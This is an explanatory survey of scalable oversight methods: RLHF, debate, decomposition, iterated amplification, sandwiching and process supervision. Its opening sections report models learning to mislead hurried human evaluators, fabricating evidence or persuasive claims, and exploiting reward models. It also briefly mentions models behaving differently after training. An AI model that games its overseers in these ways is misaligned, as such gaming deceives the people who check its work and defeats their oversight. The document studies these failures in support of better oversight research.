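# Scalable oversight methods classified by how they extend the overseer

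## How an overseer's judgement trains a model, and five ways to extend it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their overseers cannot reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to give models reliable labels, rewards or critiques in a way that stays effective after the models reach roughly human-level performance. Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016, and proposals under that name have multiplied since. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tells its students that there is no clear consensus on what the term includes. Nearly all the proposals start from a training procedure that works well as long as a person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

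### The feedback loop and where it fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a task, such as summarising a passage or writing a program, for which the model produces two or more outputs. An overseer (the person, or the weaker model standing in for a person, whose judgement trains or checks the system) picks the best one. Human judgements cost too much to collect for every output, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each output a score r. The usual training rule assumes that the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), and adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Developers then update the original model, called the policy, so that its outputs earn higher scores, and repeat the process.

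The policy in this loop learns about quality only from the overseer's verdicts, and each verdict contains little information. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), puts the information in one comparison at a single bit, or slightly more if the rater can declare a tie, however long the rater thought about it.

Training on an overseer's judgement becomes unreliable when the overseer cannot judge the output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward reflects whether the output is correct, as a group of experts without a time limit would decide. The human reward comes from one person in a hurry. The proxy reward comes from a reward model or another automatic substitute, and it is the only one the policy trains on. The three roughly agree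 on easy tasks. On hard tasks, a policy can raise the proxy reward by producing work that looks right, and because the proxy reflects human weaknesses, the same work also convinces human evaluators. BlueDot gives an old example from robotics, in which a system learned to hover a simulated hand in front of a ball, where it appeared to be grasping it.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset, and another to solve programming problems from the APPS dataset. Both datasets come with ground truth (correct answers or full sets of tests), which the experimenters had and the evaluators did not. Thirty-five freelance evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. After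 RLHF, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, while the share of correct programs barely changed. With a reward model that imitated human judgements of the story task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The question-answering model had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests people tend to write.

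The short time limits deliberately weakened these evaluators. A hurried reader of a long story was meant to stand in for an unhurried reader of material beyond their ability, but nobody knows how good a stand-in this is. The proxy for programming was also crude, because it rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. Still, it correlated with the students' actual verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one human and another.

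*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies an extreme case of the same tendency by rewarding a model only for the change in a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Few developers would choose such a reward on purpose, but an overseer who can't check anything in an output and judges it by how convincing it is gives nearly the same reward.

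How much harm a bad judge does depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose a developer draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, and the score has correlation ρ with true quality. If the errors are random noise, the expected gain is ρ times what a perfect score would deliver. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) confirms this in a simulation where, with ρ = 0.5 and N = 4,096, selection achieves 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. Selection therefore still helps when the judge is noisy. Systematic errors are worse, because the model learns to exploit them during training. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a policy optimizes against a fixed reward model, the proxy score keeps rising while the true score peaks and then falls. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* concludes that a model cannot improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good from bad. Much of the field accepts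 this, but researchers who work on generalization from weak labels do not.

### When checking is easier than producing

RLHF already relies on people's ability to recognise good work that they could not produce. For example, people who could not write a good summary can often recognise one. Shah and colleagues compare the move from demonstrating a behaviour to rating it with the difference between the complexity classes P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the example of the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. One can check a proposed route by confirming that each vertex on the list has an edge to the next, but nobody has a fast general method for finding a route, and none exists unless P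 = NP. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the difference is the time that search takes, since anyone with a checker can eventually produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing each. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that psychologists know a similar asymmetry in memory, where recognising a name is easier than recalling it.

The gap can also vanish or reverse. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing a correct answer gets easier as correct answers become more common, because the producer needs only one of them, while the checker must judge whatever answer it is given. Its example is a pair of graphs with different structure (non-isomorphic graphs), which anyone can draw by adding an edge to one of two identical graphs. Deciding whether an arbitrary pair has the same structure is much harder. The paper calls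 that problem NP-hard, which has not been proved, but no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. For factual recall, an earlier evaluation of the model Qwen-2 found no gap on a set of questions, but *The Future of Facts* disputes that this means facts have no gap.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well 29 models check mathematical proofs. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad problems, and the models then graded the same steps. Each model was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so approving everything earns 50%. GPT-5 reached 86.5%. Llama-3.3-70B reached 54.3%, and its two published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced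 only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, yet judged whole solutions with a balanced accuracy of 78%. Those two figures are on different scales, but they suggest that this model could check proofs it could not write. The strongest models have improved since these 2025 tests, but the weak checkers' tendency to approve most steps matters more here, because an overseer is assumed to be weaker than the model it oversees.

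Outside mathematics and code, the check is usually a judgement of quality rather than an exact test. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, selecting by such a judgement raises expected quality but does not guarantee a correct output. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* is stricter, requiring a usable verifier to be accurate, take little effort compared with producing the answer, and stay robust when a system trains against it. It finds all three properties together only in formal settings such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games.

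However, the same output can become easier to check if the overseer's task changes. Shah and colleagues describe a legal contract of several thousand pages, which would take expert lawyers a very long time to verify. If a second AI system points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can quickly decide whether the flaw is real. Most proposals for scalable oversight aim to change the overseer's task in a similar way.

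### Five places to change the loop

We can group scalable oversight methods into five families by what they change in the RLHF loop: the question the overseer is asked, whether there is an opponent, the help the evaluator gets, the form of the answer, or how the learner uses the labels.

- Decomposition changes the question. It splits a task into smaller tasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole, or asks the overseer to judge each step of a piece of work instead of its final result alone (process supervision).
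- Debate adds an opponent. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, whose verdict sets their rewards, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.
- Assisted evaluation gives the evaluator help. An AI system supplies critiques, meaning statements of what is wrong with an output, or answers the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator still decides.
- Checkable answers change the form of the work. The system that produces an answer, the prover, must attach a justification that a weaker system, the verifier, can check.
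- Generalization from trusted data changes what the learner makes of the labels. Developers train on cases where they have good reason to believe the labels, or knowingly on a weaker supervisor's imperfect ones, and rely on the model to be right where nobody can check.

Some proposals make two of these changes at once, and researchers disagree about how to classify them. The classification is still useful because each change depends on a different assumption. Decomposition fails if a task has no manageable parts. Debate fails if the honest side cannot expose a lie in the time available, and a critic does not help an evaluator who believes whatever it writes. A method that relies on generalization can avoid all of these problems and still fail if the model learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

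### Other ways of dividing the field

Shah and colleagues order the methods as responses to a series of difficulties, each leading to the next. If people can easily demonstrate a behaviour, or an algorithm can verify it, no special oversight is necessary. If demonstrations take too much effort, people rate outputs instead, as in RLHF. If outputs become too hard to rate, an AI system writes critiques to help the rater. If the rater can't judge the critiques either, another system criticises those, and continuing this process leads naturally to debate. In the complexity analogy, a judge with limited computing time can solve problems in NP by checking answers directly, and problems in the far larger class PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides play perfectly. Other forms of recursive assistance follow debate, in which people combine answers to easier subquestions or use trained helpers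 to evaluate harder work.

Google DeepMind groups all of this under the name "amplified oversight". The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood every reason behind the AI system's output and had unlimited time to reflect. The plan puts weak-to-strong generalization under a separate heading about "sidestepping" the improvement of oversight. This method trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, in the hope that the model will perform better than the supervisor. It accepts the flawed signal and relies on finding a training set-up that generalizes well anyway. The researchers say they have more hope of improving the signal through debate than of controlling generalization well enough to rely on it. The plan covers process supervision in another passage, on getting more information out of each judgement.

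Others draw only one line, in the same place. Peter Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, separate scalable oversight ("improve our evaluation ability") from weak-to-strong generalization ("just generalize correctly"). *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) instead lists weak-to-strong generalization among the scalable oversight protocols, next to debate. The disagreement is mostly about what "oversight" means. Weak-to-strong generalization is a way to learn well from a poor signal, so it falls outside oversight if the term refers to the quality of the signal, but counts if the term means ending up with a model that behaves well on work nobody can check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) divides the field into adversarial protocols and studies of weak evaluators that judge or train stronger models, which puts weak judges and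 weak teachers in one group. But a weak judge has to reach the right verdict, while a weak teacher can be wrong quite often if the student does not pick up the errors.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates oversight that produces a training signal (the labels, rewards or comparisons from which a model learns) from oversight at deployment, where a person decides whether to accept one answer from one model. This distinction applies to all five families. A debate, for example, can serve either purpose, but the demands on the judge differ because debaters trained on a judge's verdicts adapt to that judge's weaknesses.

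*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to the classification rule used here. It asks how debate, learned evaluators and step-by-step rewards each shift the burden of evaluation, and argues that it is too early to rank them for agents in production. That seems right, since researchers need a common test to compare them at all.

### Sandwiching

The obstacle to such a test is that if nobody can judge the output, nobody can tell whether the oversight worked. Ajeya Cotra suggested a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She wanted to study what she called fuzzy tasks, which have no automatic measure of success. Medical advice is a fuzzy task, but Go is not, because winning and losing supply the training signal however strange the moves look. She proposed a method called sandwiching, which takes a model that is more capable at a task than one group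 of people and less capable than another, and looks for ways for the weaker group to reproduce the stronger group's judgements.

Bowman and colleagues turned this into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using any oversight method they like but no help or written material from the experts. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. The aim is a method with which non-experts succeed at the first attempt and are right to be confident, since there will be no experts to check the work once models surpass everyone.

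Most experiments simplify this setup, often by using an answer key instead of experts, and sometimes by having participants only talk to the model rather than retrain it. Bowman and colleagues did both in the first such experiment, where people using an unreliable chat assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did without it.

Whether a sandwiching result will hold for future AI systems depends on how the experimenter creates the gap between overseer and model. Shah and colleagues describe the usual choices. Hiding information from the judge, such as the story that the questions are about, does not weaken the judge's reasoning, but a future AI system may also reason and persuade better than its overseer. Using a small language model as the judge does weaken the reasoning, perhaps so much that the judge cannot follow an argument at all. A reader of Cotra's post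 commented that business owners who need contracts and lawyers who do not know what the owners want have faced a similar gap for centuries, and did not think that anyone had found a good solution in practice. Cotra conceded that her proposed projects do not directly address a model that behaves well in training in order to act differently later.

### A report of 1,024 claims

An invented example makes it possible to measure how much work oversight takes. An AI system writes a report of 1,024 claims, at most one of them false, and the report is correct only if every claim is true. The overseer can't judge the report as a whole but can check any single claim. Each check has a 2% chance of being wrong, whether the claim is true or false.

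Suppose that in the ordinary feedback loop, the overseer has time to check ten claims at random and rejects the report if any of them looks false. If the overseer mistakes a true claim for a false one 2% of the time, they will reject an entirely true report with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. They will reject a report with one false claim 19.1% of the time. The reward hardly depends on whether the report is true, so a confident tone or tidy formatting that sways the overseer even slightly will influence what the model learns more than accuracy does.

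If the overseer checks every claim, it makes 1,024 checks and catches the false claim 98% of the time, but it also wrongly flags about 20 true ones. A report with no false claims would get no flags only about once in a billion times. Checking each claim three times and taking the majority verdict cuts the error rate to about 0.12% and the wrong flags to about 1.2 per report, but requires 3,072 checks. These lower figures assume that the overseer's mistakes are independent. If a claim misleads the overseer for the same reason every time, the second and third checks repeat the first mistake, and the report still gets about 20 wrong flags.

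## Splitting a question into parts the overseer can answer

The 1,024-claim report is convenient for an overseer because it divides neatly into claims that a person can judge one at a time. Decomposition relies on hard questions in general being divisible in a similar way. This assumption is called the factored cognition hypothesis, after a project by Ought, a non-profit that tested it on human volunteers and contractors. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the overall problem.

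Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone with a computer has 15 minutes to answer a question. They can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but they can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose they can delegate to 100 copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes and return their answers instantly. These assistants add 25 hours of thinking. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, and a third adds 250,000, which is about 28 years of nonstop thinking. Still, nobody spends more than 15 minutes. The hypothesis holds only if thinking in such short pieces can replace long study.

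In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this tree with no bottom layer. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which gives exactly the answers that the same person would give with the machine's help. He called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it gives a precise meaning to what a person would conclude with far more time to think, and a training procedure can try to approximate it. Christiano suspected that a version built by imitating people would be less capable than the learning system used to build it.

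### Iterated amplification

A model can play the part of the copies. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training procedure called iterated amplification. Let H be the overseer and X the current model. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a question Q from the range of questions that X should learn to answer.
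2. H asks a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. H does this a fixed number of times and can use earlier answers to choose the next subquestion.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A.
4. Train X to give the answer A when it receives Q directly.
5. Start again with the improved X.

Steps 2 and 3 are amplification, which makes an overseer more capable by giving it copies of a model to delegate to. Step 4 is distillation, in which one model learns to produce directly what a slower, larger process produces. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for this version, in which the model copies the amplified system's answers.

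One of the 2018 tasks shows how each round of training lets H and X answer harder questions. A fixed shuffle moves each of 64 numbers to a new position, and the question is where the number 3 ends up after 20 shuffles. H knows only that 20 shuffles are 10 shuffles done twice. H asks X where 3 goes after 10 shuffles, and if X answers 41, H asks where 41 goes after 10 more. At the start of training, X answers at random, so H gets only the simplest questions right. X learns those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns these too. Once X can answer questions about 20 shuffles in one step, H can use X to answer questions about 40.

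### What each round keeps and what it loses

The procedure has no outside measure of a good answer, so the goal exists only in how H chooses subquestions and combines the results. When H compares two plans for a city's transit system, for example, H has to decide which risks are acceptable and how much convenience is worth. The hope is that X learns these value judgements together with the facts. If the copies of X answer H's questions honestly and H combines the answers carefully, the result should be one that H would endorse, and so should a faithful imitation of it. Supporters have disagreed about whether this requires the copies to share H's values or only to answer each question honestly.

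Each round also loses some accuracy. X scores slightly below the amplified system it imitates, and the amplified system needs several correct subanswers to answer a deeper question correctly. In the shuffling task, it needs two each time the number of shuffles doubles. Suppose X correctly answers 99% of questions involving two or three shuffles. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy falls to about 85% after four more doublings, at 32 to 63 shuffles, even with perfect imitation.

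Distillation also discards the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage because X can learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, and these may be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But an overseer can no longer look up the subanswers behind a distilled answer. *An overview of 11 proposals* therefore pairs imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, in which the amplified system also oversees the model during training.

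### The 2018 experiments on algorithms

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic tasks. Besides the shuffles, X had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, find the value of a variable from a list of 64 definitions, find the root of a tree, and add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern. X had access to the whole problem, while H was a short program that could look up only single facts, such as whether a link exists between two points. To reduce the number of calls to H, the researchers trained another model to predict H's questions and how H would combine the answers. This model then produced the training data for X.

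With amplification, X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as with supervised learning from the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task. Learning how to split these problems therefore took far less supervision than learning to solve them from examples.

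Splitting a problem well can also help H catch errors. For example, to find the distance from one point to another, H asks X for the first stop on the route, then checks that a link to this stop exists. If it doesn't, H returns a question mark instead of an answer. Errors don't have to grow as they do in the shuffling calculation if H can easily check for bad subanswers.

The researchers hand-wrote the rules for splitting each task. They say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, which is the hypothesis's main claim.

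### Summarising books from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, moved to a task with no exact algorithm: summarising books. A person normally has to read a novel to judge a summary of it, so the OpenAI team cut each book into passages short enough for GPT-3, which could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The model summarised each passage, usually to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. A program then joined neighbouring summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarised the joined text. The process repeated until one summary covered the whole book.

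Labellers wrote example summaries at every level and compared pairs of summaries from the model, which the team then used for RLHF. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so they didn't have to read the book. Otherwise, each piece of training data for whole-book summaries would have cost more than 50 times as much. The team describes the method as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It can also count as recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, because the lower-level summaries help a person judge the higher-level ones.

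The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but were clearly better on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

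Whole books also scored well below any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. Another cause may be that the model worked from its own summaries, which differed from the ones in its training data because an earlier version had written those. Training on the upper levels did not clearly help. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that joins them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the final whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

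The team did not use the distillation step of iterated amplification, which would have trained a single model to read a book and write the summary. A person who doubted a fact in a summary could therefore trace it down the tree to the original passage, which would have been impossible after distillation.

### People who each see one piece

Ought used people in its experiments because the language models of the time could not reason about open-ended questions. In a relay in late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on 40 mathematical programming problems, working only from the notes and code of earlier players. They solved four problems in a total of 48 hours of work. On one problem, a chain of 41 players failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. The players had little practice, and many problems received only a few turns,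 so the result is weak evidence of how well a trained group could do. Ought (2018) called its early runs exploratory and did not count them as substantial evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why the organisation switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, overseers don't need to reproduce that ability piece by piece, and judging an answer is often easier than finding one. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Each of these also got two competing answers, and another judge with the same limits chose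 between them.

These trees became very large. One extreme case had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, who had not reached a verdict after two months. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single path through the tree, an idea also central to debate. At the time, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) ran a smaller experiment with results it could score. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and another expert added quotes that undermined them. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 2,722 judgements of 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false.

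Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With a tree of subclaims and quotes, averaging about four steps, the procedure accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Under a different rule, the procedure accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones. Judges often disagreed about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims an average probability above 50%. The experiment shows that people who see only fragments can catch some bad arguments, but it doesn't show that trees with subclaims work better than a claim with quotes alone.

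In the same period, researchers began using language models to split the questions. Ought built a system around GPT-2 that split questions into parts for a search engine and correctly answered about 30% of a set of multi-part questions. EleutherAI, an open research group, used decomposition to help GPT-3 complete arithmetic tasks that it otherwise could not do.

### What reliability costs

Even well-trained participants made mistakes, so Ought concluded that several people would have to do each piece of work and then vote. If the 1,024-claim report is sound and each claim is checked once, with a 2% chance of error, the checks raise about 20 false alarms. With seven independent checks per claim, the majority is wrong only if at least four checks are, which has a probability of about 0.0000053. A sound report then gets no false alarms about 99.5% of the time, but the number of checks rises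 from 1,024 to 7,168.

Even a few shared errors limit the improvement. If the total error rate stays at 2% but every checker misjudges the same two claims in every thousand, one error in ten is shared. The last column of the table shows the result in this case.

| Checks per claim | Total checks | Expected wrong verdicts, independent errors | Expected wrong verdicts, one error in ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|
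| 1 | 1,024 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 7,168 | 0.005 | 2.05 |

Beyond five checks, extra votes add almost nothing. If all errors were shared, voting wouldn't help at all. This is a problem for HCH, where every worker is a copy of the same person, and for iterated amplification, where every assistant is a copy of the same model. The same things are likely to mislead all the copies. Asking about a claim in a different way, or looking for a different kind of evidence, should help more than asking another copy the same question.

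Combining the parts is also easier in this example than it usually is. A program can do it, because the report is correct exactly when every claim is. If a person had to combine the claims in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on until one verdict was left, that would add 1,023 judgements, for a total of 2,047. With a 2% chance of error in each, about 41 would be wrong on average. Deciding each one by a majority of seven independent votes would reduce that to about 0.01, but would take 14,329 judgements.

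### Do hard questions come apart?

Decomposition as a general method of oversight assumes that every hard question can be split into a tree of parts that are each easy enough for the overseer, and that errors don't accumulate as the answers are combined. Voting and built-in tests help with the errors, but not with questions that can't be split this way.

Splitting a text can remove information that a part needs. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described a marriage proposal. The error occurred even though the model also received summaries of earlier passages, which were meant to prevent such mistakes. Those summaries cannot help with a mystery novel, where a detail may become important only 200 pages later. A more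 flexible method could let the worker ask what is happening in the scene, as H can in iterated amplification. But the worker would still have to notice that something is missing, which is difficult when the misreading is as plausible as the marriage proposal.

Other faults are visible only in the whole. Resentment between two characters can be a main theme of a book yet build up through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. All 1,024 claims in a report can be true while the report misleads its readers by leaving out the one study that contradicts it. Ought's judges had similar trouble. In 8 of the 9 cases where they accepted a false claim under the more lenient rule, they missed that key evidence was absent. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they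 were older, but that information was spread over a text up to 5,000 characters long, and no short quote could show it. Ought proposed larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words, but had not tried either.

A subquestion could also ask what evidence is missing from a report. This would catch some omissions if somebody in the tree knows enough about the subject to say what the report should include.

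Knowledge that people can't put into words is probably the hardest case. An experienced editor may notice that a translated sentence is wrong long before they can say why, and they can't pass this skill on in written messages, which are all that the workers in HCH have. Christiano and colleagues' partial answer is that the trained model doesn't have to follow the overseer's way of splitting the task, so it can learn to recognise bad sentences itself. Ought's answer was to let experts or trained models produce the work however they can, and to split up only the evaluation. Both replies make it more plausible that the system will be capable, but they don't give the overseer a way to check a judgement that the system can't explain.

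Christiano and colleagues also argue that the assumption is weaker than it sounds. Dividing the labour can be useful even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of X with a human coordinator do only 10% better than one copy, X has something better than itself to learn from. The copies can work one after another, which suits tasks that people can't do in parallel, and they have no office politics or competing interests. Human organisations often achieve much more than individuals despite these difficulties.

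The comparison with organisations supports the claim that many valuable tasks can be divided, but it is weaker evidence that nearly all of them can. Companies tend to form around work that is easy to divide, and their employees spend years learning context that a worker in Ought's tree never gets. The 10% improvement must also recur in every round, and on the questions that matter. If an evaluation depends on one subquestion that nobody can split or answer, improvements in the rest of the tree won't make the final verdict reliable.

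Defenders can fairly reply that Ought's experiments were far too small to settle the matter, since a few dozen people can't show what a tree of millions would do. But for the same reason, experiments with people could never have given the hypothesis much support. Tests with models can be much larger, but their results depend on how well the models split the questions.

BlueDot reported in early 2024 that there was little safety research on decomposition as a method in its own right, because breaking all problems into simple parts is very hard in practice. Many startups were splitting tasks between copies of a model by then, but they did it to make products more capable. Oversight researchers still use parts of the idea, for example in labels on individual steps of reasoning, in debate, and in a 2026 trial of delegating subtasks.

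In 2021, Wu and colleagues had to split books into parts partly because their model could take in only a few pages at once. Current models can read a whole novel, but the person judging the summary reads no faster than before, so splitting is now mainly useful for evaluation, as Ought suggested in 2019.

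## Judging each step instead of the final result

In process supervision, the overseer judges each step in light of the earlier ones, rather than judging only the final result, as in outcome supervision. The steps follow one another in time, unlike the separate subquestions that people answered in Ought's trees. Process supervision suits work that already comes in steps, such as a mathematical derivation or a series of actions on a computer.

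Outcome supervision is easy when an answer key exists, but bad work can lead to a correct result. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in both numbers and writing 1/4. The answer is right, so the model gets the same reward as if it had divided both numbers by 16. The same trick turns 13/34 into 1/4, although 13/34 is about 0.38. Rewarding the first answer makes the model more likely to use the trick on the second problem, whereas someone judging the steps would have rejected it at once. Outcome supervision can also be too harsh, since a model that gets nine steps right and slips on the tenth gets no reward.

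### Building a step scorer

As in RLHF, a reward model replaces the human judges. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a question q and a complete solution x, and estimates p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes the question and the solution only up to step t. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), it estimates p_t = PRM([q, x_1 … x_(t−1)], x_t), the probability that step t is correct.

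Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a PRM as follows:

1. A language model writes many solutions, with each step on its own line.
2. People label each step positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), and stop at the first negative one.
3. Another language model learns to predict the label after each step.
4. To score a new solution, a program multiplies the probabilities of all its steps. The result estimates the chance that the whole solution is sound.

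If labellers stop at the first mistake, their work takes close to the same effort as outcome supervision, because without an answer key, a person checking whether a derivation is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway. The label is also more informative. A ten-step solution can have its first mistake at any of the ten steps or have no mistake, so the label contains up to about 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for a verdict of right or wrong.

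Multiplying the step probabilities penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.67. A ten-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.70 and the rest at 0.99 scores almost as well, at 0.64. Using the lowest step score instead would separate them clearly, at 0.98 and 0.70. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' experiments, where results stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% whichever rule they used and however they counted neutral steps.

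### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The DeepMind team used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version of the model to imitate human-written solutions, which the team counted as process supervision. They prompted another with five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each version generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

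The team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that still contain at least one wrong step. Annotators estimated trace error from 200 problems per model.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
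| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions that an ORM rated highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Outcome supervision did nearly as well as process supervision on final answers, with one to four tokens of labels per question instead of hundreds, but it did much worse on reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

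The trace error figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both annotators marked would lower the 19.8% in the first row to 7.9%, while counting every mistake that either one marked would raise it to 31.7%.

The ORM did surprisingly well at reducing bad reasoning. Its step-by-step predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to spoil the result. For example, manipulating a customer may lead to a better satisfaction rating.

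Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to the MATH dataset, whose competition problems are harder, and collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions by a model built on GPT-4. They mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have missed a mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

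Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the process-supervised reward model (PRM) selected a correct one 78.2% of the time. It did better than the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

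Because the two reward models had been trained on different data, the researchers also trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. The researchers concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better.

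Neither study tested people judging work beyond their own ability, which is a large gap for scalable oversight. Uesato's annotators had a reference solution, and OpenAI's labellers had the correct final answer. OpenAI also used its PRM only to choose between finished solutions, so the model writing them never adapted to the PRM's mistakes. Uesato's team trained a model against a PRM, but for at most five rounds, and the error rates barely changed.

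### Step scoring at scale

Large-scale training soon shifted toward judging the final result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes training on mathematics, code and logic with simple rules that check the final answer and its format. A version that learned without human-written solutions improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

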